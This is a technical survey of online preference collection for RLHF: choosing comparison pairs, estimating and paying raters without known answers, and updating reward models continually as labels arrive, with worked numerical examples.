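A prompt may be so easy that all 16 responses are equally good, in which case no pair is worth a label. Asghari and colleagues leave the choice of prompts to future work. Liu and colleagues describe a method that chooses conversations and annotators together by D-optimality, a criterion from experimental design that maximises the determinant of the information matrix. In the example above, V has a determinant of 100 × 4 = 400. One more comparison about length would raise it to 404, while one about citations would raise it to 500, so the citation comparison is the better choice. (A full calculation also gives less weight to comparisons with predictable outcomes.)

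Such calculations treat the reward model as approximately linear around its current parameters, but Liu and colleagues note that nobody has fully studied how good this approximation is for deep networks. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) offers a related design whose guarantee on the number of labels depends on the particular problem, not just the worst case.

The most direct test of choosing both prompts and pairs found little benefit. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then picked the pairs of responses to those prompts with the largest difference in the rewards implied by the policy's probabilities. The study trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, using reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. Active selection did not consistently improve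 the win rate over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

Active selection did prevent some failures. Gemma-2B sometimes collapsed when trained for harmlessness with random selection. Its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 percentage points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while active selection kept the change below half a point. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

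Oh and colleagues suggest that a capable policy's responses are informative enough for random pairs to work well. Their experiment doesn't establish whether this holds for reward models, because it used no ensemble of scoring heads and it favoured pairs that the policy distinguished confidently. The extra computing time needed to select pairs is also less of an obstacle when a person takes a minute or more to label each one.

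### The argument that exploration is unnecessary

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes a theoretical case against deliberate exploration. In its algorithm, one response comes from the current policy and the other from the starting model. After each label, the algorithm finds the reward function that best fits the data, then the best policy for that function under the KL penalty. It uses no exploration bonuses or uncertainty estimates.

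They measure its performance by regret, the total shortfall compared with always using the best policy. After T comparisons, the regret is at most on the order of

e^η × d × log(NT/δ)

where N is the number of candidate reward functions, d measures how complex they are, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and η is larger when the KL penalty is weaker. Regret that grows only logarithmically means that the policy quickly becomes nearly as good as the best one. Earlier algorithms achieved the same growth under the Bradley–Terry model, but only with deliberate exploration.

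The result depends on how close the penalty keeps the best policy to the starting model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy can make any response at most e^η times as likely as the starting model does. With η = 1, a response that the starting model writes once in 1,000 attempts can become at most 2.7 times as common. Missing it therefore does little harm, and the starting model still produces it occasionally. With η = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so a response that the starting model almost never writes could become the usual one. The ratio of rewards to penalty is the same in Li and Yan's example, where an algorithm could waste 11,000 comparisons on two bad responses.

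The proof also assumes that the true reward function is one of the candidates and that each conversation has a single turn. In small simulations with six possible responses and η = 1, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than the exploring algorithms. Wu and colleagues expected this because their theory predicts that its regret grows at the same rate but with a larger constant. Exploration could therefore still save many labels without contradicting the theory. The theory is most reassuring for developers planning modest changes to an already good model.

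### Ambiguous comparisons and crowd labels

Uncertainty rules can fail because the heads' disagreement only estimates how informative a label would be. Zhou and Biyik tested several rules on 12 simulated control tasks, with small reward models and 60 comparisons per run. With synthetic labels, choosing comparisons by information gain significantly outperformed random selection for three of the five methods of estimating uncertainty. When they instead chose comparisons by the variance of the predicted choices, the two best-performing methods did no better than with random selection.

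Unlike DeepMind's rule, this second rule counts only which response each head predicts will win. If one head gives response A a 49% chance of winning and another gives it 51%, the rule treats this as complete disagreement, even though the probabilities are nearly identical and the reward model would learn almost nothing from a label. A developer who uses this rule will therefore collect many labels on near-ties. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues also selected comparisons by ensemble disagreement and found that it made results worse on some tasks.

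Zhou and Biyik repeated their experiment with published crowd-sourced labels. None of the five methods learned to predict the choices well, and active selection did not beat random selection for any of them. They think this is probably because the labels came from people with different preferences. Careless answers could have had the same effect. The experiment used control tasks and very few comparisons, so it is weak evidence about how a large language reward model would perform. But the positive results for language models above come from simulated labels, so this failure with human labels is hard to dismiss.

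Real raters probably make more mistakes on confusing pairs than a simulated rater that follows the Bradley–Terry model. If they gave the wrong answer 25% of the time on the C–D pair, the heads' predictions for the recorded label would change from 10%, 50% and 90% to 30%, 50% and 70%, and the information gain would fall from 0.35 bits to 0.08. An easier pair, with predictions of 50%, 70% and 90% and no labelling errors, would give 0.10 bits. The rule would still choose C–D, because the heads' predictions don't account for labelling errors.

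Strange responses cause a similar problem. The heads may disagree about a garbled answer only because their training data contained nothing like it, and the label trains the reward model on text that the policy hardly ever produces. One such label is useful if it stops the policy from exploiting a wrongly high score, but collecting fifty is wasteful.

A sensible precaution is to choose perhaps a fifth of the pairs at random and check whether the deliberately selected pairs improve predictions on held-out random comparisons. If they don't, the developer can return to random selection. The random pairs also help with later statistical estimates, which are harder to make from selectively chosen pairs.

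### Showing uncertain responses to users

Users may rely on a bad response, whereas paid annotators lose nothing by reading one. None of these studies measured this harm to users. Asghari and colleagues evaluated each policy on responses generated by choosing the most likely token at every step, but they used random sampling to generate the responses for comparison. Their win rates therefore describe the trained model rather than the more variable responses that users would have seen during collection. The regret in Wu and colleagues' theory also omits part of the harm, because it includes only the current policy's response and not the starting model's.

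Zhang and colleagues suggest that exploration can temporarily make a model worse, since scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, fell in the second round before partly recovering. This is poor evidence because the score for plain DPO, which has no exploration bonus, fell the most, from 32.8% to 30.8%, while their method's fell from 32.8% to 32.2%.

Selection also makes users wait. A chatbot can normally display a response as it writes, but under the DeepMind rule, the system has to finish and score all 16 responses before choosing two. The user then has to read both.

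A large product can spread this burden across many users. If one in ten users who see a pair makes a choice, collecting 20,000 labels requires showing 200,000 pairs. At a million conversations a day, that is 2% of conversations for ten days. The average harm would be small, but a bad answer about medication could still seriously harm one person. It seems safer to send uncertain pairs on such topics to paid specialists and ask users only about prompts where a poor response is just annoying.

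## Judging and paying raters without known answers

A developer can test hired raters for carelessness, but the usual tests don't work for users who bring their own prompts. The developer then has to judge the users from their labels alone, and a careless person's labels can look much like those of a careful person with unusual tastes.

### Checks for a hired team

The simplest check is to mix in test questions with known answers. For comparisons, these have to be pairs on which all careful raters would agree, such as a correct answer and a garbled one. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) presents a way to find such pairs with a reward model. A person should still review the pairs, because otherwise the test could favour raters who share the reward model's mistakes.

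Another common check is to have an expert label some of the same comparisons. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Humans Help LLMs* why this is inefficient. In their model, a rater judges some comparisons carefully and chooses at random on the rest. Suppose careful people split 70 to 30 on every comparison. A rater who is always careful then agrees with a careful expert only 58% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of comparisons agrees 56.4% of the time. It takes about 3,800 checked comparisons for that gap to be twice its standard error.

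Even the best possible test, which uses the true split of opinion on each comparison, needed 100 to 500 comparisons per rater on three of four datasets. A company that can afford that many expert labels could hire the experts as raters instead.

Liu, Wang and colleagues recommend showing raters some of their own comparisons again. If a rater who is always careful repeats the earlier choice 95% of the time, one who is careful on 80% of comparisons repeats it 86% of the time. About 60 repeats are enough to tell them apart. The developer should swap the positions of the two responses the second time, so that someone who always clicks on the left contradicts the earlier choice. Repeats can't catch a rater who always picks the longer response.

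None of these checks suits users, because the developer doesn't choose their prompts, can't reasonably ask them to judge the same pair twice, and would need an expert to review every new conversation.

### Inferring users' attentiveness

In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li propose generating the two responses with models of unequal strength. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's response more often than people who click at random. The chance that a user picks it is

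P = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where μ is the stronger model's win rate among careful raters, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for constant care.

Suppose the stronger model wins 70% of careful comparisons and a user picks it 14 times in 20. This record is about five times as likely from an attentive user as from a random one:

(0.7/0.5)¹⁴ × (0.3/0.5)⁶ = 5.2

If half of all users are attentive and the rest click at random, the probability that this user is attentive is 84%. Reaching odds of 19 to 1, or 95%, takes about 36 comparisons on average. A simple cut-off at 14 out of 20 would accept 6% of random clickers and reject 39% of attentive users.

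Most casual users never supply that many labels. In the earlier example of a large product, 2% of conversations included a pair and one user in ten made a choice. At those rates, someone who has five conversations a day would need about ten years to make 36 comparisons.

A wider gap between the models reduces the number of comparisons the developer needs from each user. If the stronger model wins 98% of the time, five comparisons are enough on average, but users then keep seeing one plainly worse response, and the reward model learns little from such easy comparisons. If the weaker model is last week's policy and the current one beats it only 55% of the time, the developer needs about 590 comparisons per user.

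The developer also doesn't know in advance how many users are attentive. Cai and Li estimate this by expectation–maximisation (EM), which starts from a guess about the whole population and uses it to calculate how attentive each user probably is. It then revises the guess to fit those results and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

A developer cannot work out both μ and η from a user's choices alone. A user who picks the stronger model's response 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 0.6, or have an attentiveness of only 0.2 if μ is 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that the developer knows μ and that it is the same for everyone. They suggest having engineers or language experts estimate it from a few tens of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, an estimate of 0.7 has a standard error of 0.065. A user who picks the stronger response 63.5% of the time would then be fully attentive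 if the true μ were one standard error below the estimate, but only about half attentive if it were one standard error above. This error matters less if the developer only ranks users and drops the lowest.

Using the same μ for everyone is harder to justify. Someone who asks only for simple translations, which both models do well, will seem careless. So will someone who likes short answers if the stronger model writes long ones. The paper suggests grouping users or taking their prompts into account.

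Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. When attentive, a user chose the response that a 27-billion-parameter reward model scored higher. In one setting, 80% of the users were attentive 98% of the time, and the others only 20% of the time. DPO on all the labels gave a 63% win rate against the starting model, and dropping the lowest-ranked fifth of users raised it to 67%. With a different set of prompts, the win rate rose from 67% to 73%. The fraction of users dropped was set to match the fraction who were careless, which a real developer wouldn't know. In another test, both responses came from the same model. The method's filter left the win rate at 59%, but filtering by the users' true attentiveness raised it to 67%.

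The simulated users all shared the same tastes and made more comparisons than most real users would. The formula may be more useful for estimating average attentiveness across all users. If careful raters choose the stronger model's responses 70% of the time and users choose them 64% of the time, average attentiveness is 0.14/0.2, or 0.7. The developer can then train the reward model assuming that 30% of user labels are random, much as Christiano and colleagues assumed 10%.

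### Estimating scores and competence together

The responses can also come from the same model if the developer judges raters by how often they choose the higher-scoring one. Since the scores themselves come from the raters' labels, the developer has to estimate scores and competence together. Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, extends the Bradley–Terry model to do this:

P(A preferred to B) = β σ(s(A) − s(B)) + (1 − β) σ(s(B) − s(A))

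Here σ is the logistic function and β is the rater's competence. A rater with β = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with β = 0.5 clicks at random, and one with β = 0 has the opposite preferences. This model is equivalent to the attentiveness formula with η = 2β − 1.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, multiply the difference in scores by the rater's competence instead:

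P(A preferred to B) = σ(β[s(A) − s(B)])

Competence now runs from −1 for an adversary, through 0 for a random clicker, to 1 for an ideal rater. The two formulas describe different weaknesses, as the chances of choosing the higher-scoring response show:

| Difference in scores | Ideal rater | Crowd-BT, β = 0.8 | Shejole and colleagues, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
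| 6 | 99.8% | 80% | 95% |

The Crowd-BT rater gets even obvious comparisons wrong, like someone who often stops paying attention, while the other rater has trouble only with small differences in quality.

Shejole and colleagues fit their model with a form of EM that alternates between estimating competence from the current scores and estimating scores from the current competence. Suppose a rater has judged ten pairs, each with a score difference of 1, and chose the higher-scoring response seven times. The best estimate of β is 0.85, because σ(0.85) = 0.7. Its standard error is about 0.7, so ten labels barely distinguish this rater from someone choosing at random. With 100 labels, the standard error falls to about 0.2.

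Estimating raters' competence helped only slightly on real labels. The larger test used 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 crowd workers judged which of two photographed people was older. The new method put 79.21% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.01% for the plain Bradley–Terry model. The gain may be small because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions. In a smaller test on the difficulty of reading passages, the new method scored 69.6%, the plain model 68.0% and Crowd-BT 70.0%. Estimating competence helped much more when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44% of all workers. The plain model then became much worse, while the new method was among those that declined least.

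Neither method can handle a stream of new responses without changes. Both give every item its own score, which works when each photograph appears in about 55 comparisons, but in online collection a response usually appears in only one. Shejole and colleagues leave RLHF to future work. Crowd-BT also needs test questions with known answers to set its initial estimates of raters' competence.

A developer could instead use the current reward model's scores to keep a running estimate of each rater's competence. A serious flaw is that raters who notice the policy exploiting an error in the reward model will choose the lower-scoring response. Their estimated competence will then fall, and their labels will count for less when they are most needed.

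It is safer to judge raters by their agreement with other people on the same comparisons. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use EM to estimate how often each rater reports a preference for A, a preference for B or a tie, given each possible true answer. Leaving out ties, suppose one rater who is right 80% of the time prefers A, and two who are right 60% of the time prefer B. The odds in favour of A are

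(0.8/0.2) / (0.6/0.4)² = 1.8

so the more reliable rater outweighs the other two. The method also gives disputed comparisons less weight in training. In its basic form, the weight is 0.88 for a unanimous comparison and 0.51 for a three-to-two split between equally reliable raters.

Huang and colleagues tested this with DPO on 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. The method classified 29% of the comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging, and the researchers discarded the ties. A Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but a Qwen model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. A simpler filter, which dropped the comparisons that annotators had been least confident about, raised the Llama model's win rate to 45.2%, about half as large a gain.

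This method can run as labels arrive if enough comparisons go to several raters. Sending a random tenth of comparisons to three people instead of one takes 20% more labels. If a hired rater makes 480 comparisons a day, colleagues would then also label about 120 of them. That should give a useful estimate of the rater's reliability within a few days, but occasional raters will remain hard to judge. Most of the very low reliability scores that Huang and colleagues found belonged to people with few labels.

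### Telling dissent from carelessness

All these methods treat disagreement as a sign of error. When competence ranges from −1 to 1, this can reverse a person's votes. If most raters like detailed answers and one consistently prefers short ones, the model may estimate that person's competence as negative and then count each of their votes for a short answer as evidence for the long one.

Some developers deliberately select raters who agree with them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. OpenAI generally rejected candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, and the researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Selecting raters this way makes sense for enforcing a company's standard, but it is a poor way to find out what the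 public wants.

Filtering by agreement isn't even a reliable way to remove spammers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, used two datasets whose creators had identified spammers partly from other evidence, such as attention checks. One contained ratings of harmful language by 123 people, including 19 spammers, and the other was a survey of 207 crowd workers, including 40 spammers. The researchers scored everyone with three standard methods and removed the lowest-scoring people first. On the survey, no method classified workers more accurately than treating them all as genuine. On the ratings, two methods did slightly better than that when they removed only a few people. Once more than about 5% of people were removed, every method tended to move the average answer away from the genuine raters' average.

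Most of the spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The spammers who did stand out gave nearly the same answer every time, while the standard methods are best at catching random answers. A rater who always gives the most common answer can score well on agreement, and so may one who always picks the longer response, if most people prefer longer responses.

Consistency is a fairer test, but it isn't neutral either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. The removed annotators therefore leaned in a particular direction rather than only adding noise.

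A developer can learn more by combining several checks:

| Rater | Repeated pair with sides swapped | Obvious test questions | Agreement with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with common tastes | Same response | Correct | High |
| Careful, with unusual tastes | Same response | Correct | Low on certain topics |
| Clicks at random | Same response half the time | Half correct | About 50% on everything |
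| Always clicks on the left | Other response | Half correct | About 50% on everything |
| Always picks the longer response | Same response | Wrong when the longer response is worse | Often high |

Fleisig and colleagues also recommend checking raters using information such as how long they spend on each task. If a rater passes these checks but often disagrees with others, the developer should keep that rater's labels at full weight.

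A reward model can also partly account for raters' different standards. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined four reward components and varied their weights according to what the rater was judging. This gave the best average results in each of three groups of simulated control tasks. But the weights don't depend on who is judging, so opposite choices on the same pair still cancel out.

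### Paying raters

Paying raters for agreement gives them a reason to hide unusual opinions. A rater who prefers response B but expects 70% of colleagues to choose A can expect to earn the bonus 70% of the time by choosing A, but only 30% of the time by answering honestly. Raters can also all earn the bonus every time without judging quality if everyone picks the longer response.

For hired teams, a developer can base the bonus on repeated comparisons and obvious test questions, which raters with unusual tastes can still pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with one that rises in proportion to the rater's results. With either bonus, the developer loses something because it can't observe quality directly. With n checks, this loss shrinks roughly as 1/√(n log n) for the fixed bonus and 1/n for the proportional one. Four times as many checks would reduce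 the loss by slightly more than half with the fixed bonus and by three quarters with the proportional one.

Peer prediction is a family of methods that pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's, without any known answers. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed one for comparisons. Suppose Ana compares responses A and B, Ben compares C and B, and Cho compares C and A. If Ana chooses A, her payment depends on the other two:

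| Ben's choice | Cho's choice | Ana's payment for choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| C over B | A over C | +2 |
| C over B | C over A | 0 |
| B over C | A over C | 0 |
| B over C | C over A | −2 |

If Ana chooses B, the signs are reversed. The idea is that if Ana finds A better than B, other people probably will too, so C should beat B more often than it beats A. If A has a score of 1, C has 0 and B has −1, then under the Bradley–Terry model C beats B 73% of the time and A 27% of the time. Ana then earns 0.92 on average by choosing A and loses 0.92 by choosing B. If all three raters click at random, they earn nothing on average. Adding 2 to every payment would avoid charging anyone.

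Chen and colleagues prove that a rater does best by answering honestly when the other raters do, and that raters can't earn more by all switching to another strategy. They tested the payments on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Over 75% of people earned a positive amount with their real rankings, compared with about half when everyone answered at random. Up to a quarter of apparently honest people therefore earned nothing or lost money, even though the researchers had chosen people with similar backgrounds to reduce disagreement. The proof assumes that raters have similar tastes, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that someone whose pay depends on the answers of people with opposite tastes might earn more by lying.

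The proof also covers only strategies based on a rater's own opinion of the pair. If everyone picks the longer response, a rater earns 2 when the third response is between the two in length and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.67. With the scores above, honest raters average about 0.33 across the three pairs because their choices are noisier. Developers would therefore still need test questions in which the longer response is worse.

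Peer prediction could work on a stream for a hired team, since a policy that writes 16 responses to each prompt provides plenty of choices for the third response. But with the same number of labels, labeling three pairs per prompt would cover only a third as many prompts. Peer prediction is less suitable when the raters are users, because other people would have to read and judge responses to users' private prompts.

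### Raters who want influence

Some raters may care more about influencing the model than about money. If the developer gives more weight to people with good records, they may misreport their opinions to improve those records. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, designed a weighting rule that makes this unprofitable. Each rater reports a probability that response A is better than B, and the system later learns which was better. It then updates the rater's weight:

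new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The step size α controls how quickly the weights change. Suppose a rater believes there is a 60% chance that A is better. The expected squared error is 0.24 for reporting 60%, 0.28 for reporting 80% and 0.40 for reporting 100%, so the rater keeps the most weight on average by reporting honestly.

Other reasonable-looking rules encourage exaggeration. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives the example of a rule that sets a rater's weight to 1 if the report is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The rater who believes 60% can expect a weight of 0.3 for honestly reporting 60%, but 0.6 for reporting 80%. The paper also shows that raters can gain weight under EM methods by siding with the majority.

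The weights separate slowly. With α = 0.2, a rater whose average squared error is 0.10 has 1.9 times the weight of one who always reports 50% (an error of 0.25) after 20 rounds, and 22 times the weight after 100. A newcomer who starts with a tenth of an established rater's weight, but whose average squared error is 0.1 lower, needs about 115 rounds to overtake them, which is more than two years of weekly updates.

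Hao and Duan prove that the rule's total regret, measured against the best single rater, grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. With 100 raters and 100 rounds, the bound allows an average excess error of 0.46 per round. Always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25, so the guarantee has no practical use over 100 rounds. Their simulation results looked much better than the bound, but the simulations used randomly generated preferences and outcomes.

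The biggest obstacle is that the rule works only if the right answer eventually becomes known. The 2026 paper applies it to questions such as whether a road was congested, which sensors can answer later, and notes that ordinary crowd tasks have no such check. When two replies differ in tact, no later measurement will show which was better. Using the majority's choice as the outcome would reward raters for predicting the majority. Even with a better measure, the rule is designed to concentrate weight on the single most accurate rater. That makes sense for traffic reports, but on questions of taste it would train the reward model on one person's preferences.

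## Updating the reward model as labels arrive

Training the reward model on only the newest labels is fast, but it can undo what the model learned from earlier ones. Retraining on all the labels prevents this but takes longer with each update.

### The cost of each procedure

Asghari and colleagues used up to 200,000 labels, or 3,125 groups of 64. A developer could process a stream of labels like this in four ways. In the table, a group-pass means training once on one group of 64 comparisons.

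| Procedure | What happens when a group arrives | Total group-passes | What the developer stores | Risk of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting | The reward model returns to its initial parameters and trains on all labels so far | 4,884,375 | All comparisons | Low |
| New labels only | The current model takes one step on the new group | 3,125 | The model | High |
| Replay | The current model trains on the new group and an equal number of old labels | About 6,250 | All comparisons, or a sample | Depends on the sample |
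| One-pass updating | The current model takes one step, adjusted by a running record of past labels | 3,125 | The model and the record | Low in theory, if only the last layer changes |

Refitting on all the groups collected so far each time a new one arrives means processing 1 + 2 + … + 3,125 groups in total. At one group per second, this takes 57 days, compared with 52 minutes for a single pass. Asghari and colleagues call frequent refitting "computationally onerous", and their continuous procedure trains on each new group instead.

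Refitting is practical if done less often. Refitting every 400 groups, as in their periodic procedure, reduces the total to 14,325 group-passes, or about four hours. Sixteen people making one comparison a minute need 27 hours to label 400 groups, so even the largest refit, which takes 52 minutes, would finish long before the next round of labels was ready.

Each refit starts from the initial parameters to reduce the risk that the model memorises the oldest labels. If it kept its parameters between rounds and trained on the full dataset each time, after eight rounds it would have trained on the oldest labels eight times and the newest only once.

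### Forgetting and replay

Training a reward model on new labels changes parameters that it also uses to score older kinds of response. The resulting loss of ability to score them is called catastrophic forgetting. *FLoRA* (2025) gives the example of a simulated robot closing a drawer, where fine-tuning the reward model on new preferences distorted scores it had already learned. The paper proposes freezing the original parameters and learning a small correction to them.

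Forgetting in a language reward model could bring back a problem the developer had already fixed. Suppose the policy starts repeating the user's question because this raises its score. Raters reject those responses, the reward model learns to score them low, and the policy stops writing them. New comparisons then contain no repeated questions, so the reward model no longer gets training data that keeps their scores low. If the scores rise again, the policy will go back to repeating questions.

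Asghari and colleagues describe no replay in their continuous procedure, and it still worked well, but the conditions were favourable because they were more regular than live traffic. The prompts came in random order, so every group had a similar mix of topics, and the simulated rater's preferences never changed.

Wolf and colleagues tested the value of old labels more directly, using simulated labels and small models. In each of four rounds, they trained the reward model on the latest 1,000 comparisons, on all the comparisons so far, or on a mixed sample of constant size. Using all the comparisons worked far better. But by the fourth round this meant 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so the benefit may come as much from having more data as from including earlier rounds. A better reward model didn't always repair the policy. When training continued from an over-optimised policy, it often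 failed to recover, and restarting from the SFT model was more reliable.

Replay is a cheaper way to keep old labels in training. *Pareto Continual Learning* (2025) gives the standard loss:

loss = λ × (loss on new labels) + (1 − λ) × (loss on replayed labels)

A higher λ makes the model adapt faster but also forget faster. The replayed labels come from a buffer of limited size, in which new comparisons replace randomly chosen old ones. If the buffer holds 6,400 comparisons, each group of 64 replaces 1% of them, and half the original comparisons are gone after 69 groups. A developer who stores every comparison can avoid this loss by sampling from the whole history.

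Replaying the labels that the reward model gets most wrong can also replay labeling mistakes. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) uses a similar method for models that write and judge responses. It queues the examples that the models judge incorrectly and returns them in later batches until the models get them right. With human comparisons, a misclick could stay in such a queue indefinitely.

Replaying randomly chosen comparisons is a safer default than replaying the most surprising ones. Suppose the reward model correctly gives one response a 95% chance of winning in each of 1,000 comparisons. About 50 labels will favor the other response. A buffer that keeps the 100 most surprising labels will contain all of these and about 50 that favor the expected winner, so a model trained on the buffer alone would learn that the expected winner wins only half the time. *SuRe* (2025), which studies replay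 for language models that learn a series of tasks, warns of a similar imbalance when surprise depends only on short labels. In its experiments, larger buffers tended to help every replay method, but choosing surprising examples did not always beat choosing at random.

### Replacing old labels with a running record

*Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses each label once and then discards it. The method assumes that a fixed network turns each response into a list of features and that the score is a weighted sum of them. For Llama-3-8B, the network's last layer provides 4,096 features. Training changes only the weights in the sum.

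Under this assumption, the total loss on past labels is shaped roughly like a bowl, with the best weights at the bottom. A curvature matrix, H, records how steeply the bowl rises in each direction. Each comparison adds

p(1 − p) zzᵀ

where z is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, and p is the predicted probability of the rater's choice. A comparison with a nearly certain outcome adds almost nothing. The update for a new label is

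new weights = old weights + η H⁻¹ (1 − p) z

where η is the step size and H includes a small starting amount and the new comparison.

Suppose the only features are length and citations. The past labels include 100 evenly matched comparisons between responses that differ by one unit of length, and 4 between responses that differ by one citation. Without its starting amount, H has 25 for length and 1 for citations on its diagonal. A rater now prefers a response that is one unit longer and has one more citation, in a comparison for which the model had predicted even odds. Ordinary gradient descent would raise both weights equally. With η = 1, the one-pass update raises the citation weight by 0.40 and the length weight by 0.016, because the past labels leave much less uncertainty about the length weight.

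Each update takes the same time however many labels came before. The full matrix for 4,096 features has 16.8 million entries and takes about 67 megabytes. The comparisons also take little space, so not having to store them matters mainly on small devices or where the developer isn't allowed to keep users' conversations.

Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true weights stay within a calculable distance of the estimate after every label. If the algorithm also chooses the most uncertain comparison each time, the policy's average shortfall from the best possible score is at most on the order of

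d √(κ/T)

where d is the number of features, T is the number of labels, and κ is larger when some comparisons are very one-sided. Four times as many labels halve the bound. Earlier research had proved the same rate for refitting on all the labels, so a single pass gives up nothing in the guarantee. *Generalized Linear Bandits* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a broader class of models.

A developer can't use the formula to decide how many labels to buy. Li and colleagues measured κ at about 172 during training. At that value, with 4,096 features and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below one point of score only after about 2.9 billion labels.

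### What the experiments measured

Li and colleagues trained reward models on 6,400 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated the responses. They picked the comparisons either at random or with the reward model. The table shows training time and accuracy on held-out comparisons.

| Reward model and comparisons | Ordinary training | One-pass updating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, random | 69.5% in 4,876 s | 69.0% in 1,456 s |
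| Llama-3-8B, chosen | 69.8% in 4,982 s | 70.4% in 1,489 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random | 67.4% in 4,653 s | 66.8% in 1,312 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chosen | 67.3% in 4,701 s | 67.1% in 1,325 s |

One-pass updating took less than a third of the time. The differences in accuracy are about as large as the variation reported for each method, so they don't show that either method is more accurate.

A threefold saving is far smaller than the difference in the amount of data processed would suggest. The labels arrived in 800 groups of 8, and refitting on all the labels so far after each group would mean processing about 400 times as many groups as going through them once. The saving may be smaller partly because each one-pass step requires extra calculations. The ordinary method also used plain gradient descent. When Li and colleagues added Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter,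 to both methods in a test with 30,000 comparisons, the one-pass method's advantage shrank.

The code also departs from the theory. For language models, it estimates the curvature from the current labels instead of building the full matrix, then adds a number that grows during training, which makes the steps smaller in every direction. This loses the distinction between length and citations in the example above. The experiments therefore support the claim about speed but are weak evidence that the method prevents forgetting.

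### Training the whole network

Most developers train the whole reward model, as Asghari and colleagues did, so the theory no longer applies. A full curvature matrix for 8 billion parameters would have 64 billion billion entries. A more basic problem is that the features change during training. Suppose the matrix indicates that past labels have already determined the weight on feature 12, which detects citations. If further training makes feature 12 respond to length instead, updates based on the matrix will still keep the weight near its old value, which is now wrong. Li and colleagues leave the problem of changing features to future work.

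The approximate method performed about as well as ordinary training when used to train every parameter of a 1-billion-parameter reward model. It can therefore work on a whole network, but without the guarantees or a clear gain in accuracy.

A developer could combine the two approaches by using the full matrix to update only the last layer after each group, and refitting the whole network every night. After each refit, the developer would recalculate the features of the stored comparisons and rebuild the matrix from them. This proposal is untested, and it still requires keeping the old comparisons.

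### When old labels stop being right

Research on continual learning usually aims for good performance on all past data. A reward model has to score the current policy's responses by current standards, so forgetting is sometimes what the developer wants. It depends on the source of the drift:

| What changed | Example | Are the old labels still right? | What to do with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | More tax questions in spring | Yes | Replay them in proportion to current topics |
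| Policy | Longer, more polished responses | Yes, but they are less relevant | Keep some to stop old faults from returning |
| Rater pool | A new team in another country | For the people who gave them | Weight each group by its share of the intended users |
| Guidelines | Raters must now penalise unsupported medical claims | Not all of them | Relabel or remove the affected comparisons |

To tell these cases apart, the developer needs to record the date, policy version, rater and guideline version with every label. It also helps to have current raters relabel a few hundred old comparisons. If they agree with the old labels about as often as two raters normally agree with each other, rating standards probably haven't changed, and a drop in the reward model's accuracy more likely comes from new prompts or responses.

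When the labelling standard changes, adding new labels to the old ones shifts the training data towards the new standard slowly. Suppose raters chose the longer response in 70% of 10,000 comparisons, and then new guidelines reduced this to 30%. After 2,000 more labels, the longer response is still the preferred one in 63% of the pooled comparisons.

### Discounting by age

When standards change gradually, or for unknown reasons, a developer can give older labels less weight. If the weight falls by 1% with each new group, a label from k groups ago has a weight of 0.99ᵏ. The weights of all past groups add up to at most

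1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

so the whole history never counts for more than 100 groups, or 6,400 labels. After a sudden change in guidelines, the new labels have half the total weight after 69 groups (about 4,400 labels) and 90% after 230 groups (about 14,700). Without discounting, a developer who already had 200,000 labels would need another 200,000 to reach half.

The disadvantage of discounting older labels is more noise. Because many of them still count a little, the discounted data are about as precise as 12,700 equally weighted labels, so the random error is about four times as large as with 200,000 equally weighted labels.

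The developer should consider elapsed time as well as the number of groups when setting the discount rate. Our 16 raters together finish a group every four minutes, so a 1% discount per group would halve a label's weight in under five hours. The reward model would then follow differences between the day and night shifts. To halve the weight in 30 days, with people labelling around the clock, the discount would have to be about 0.006% per group.

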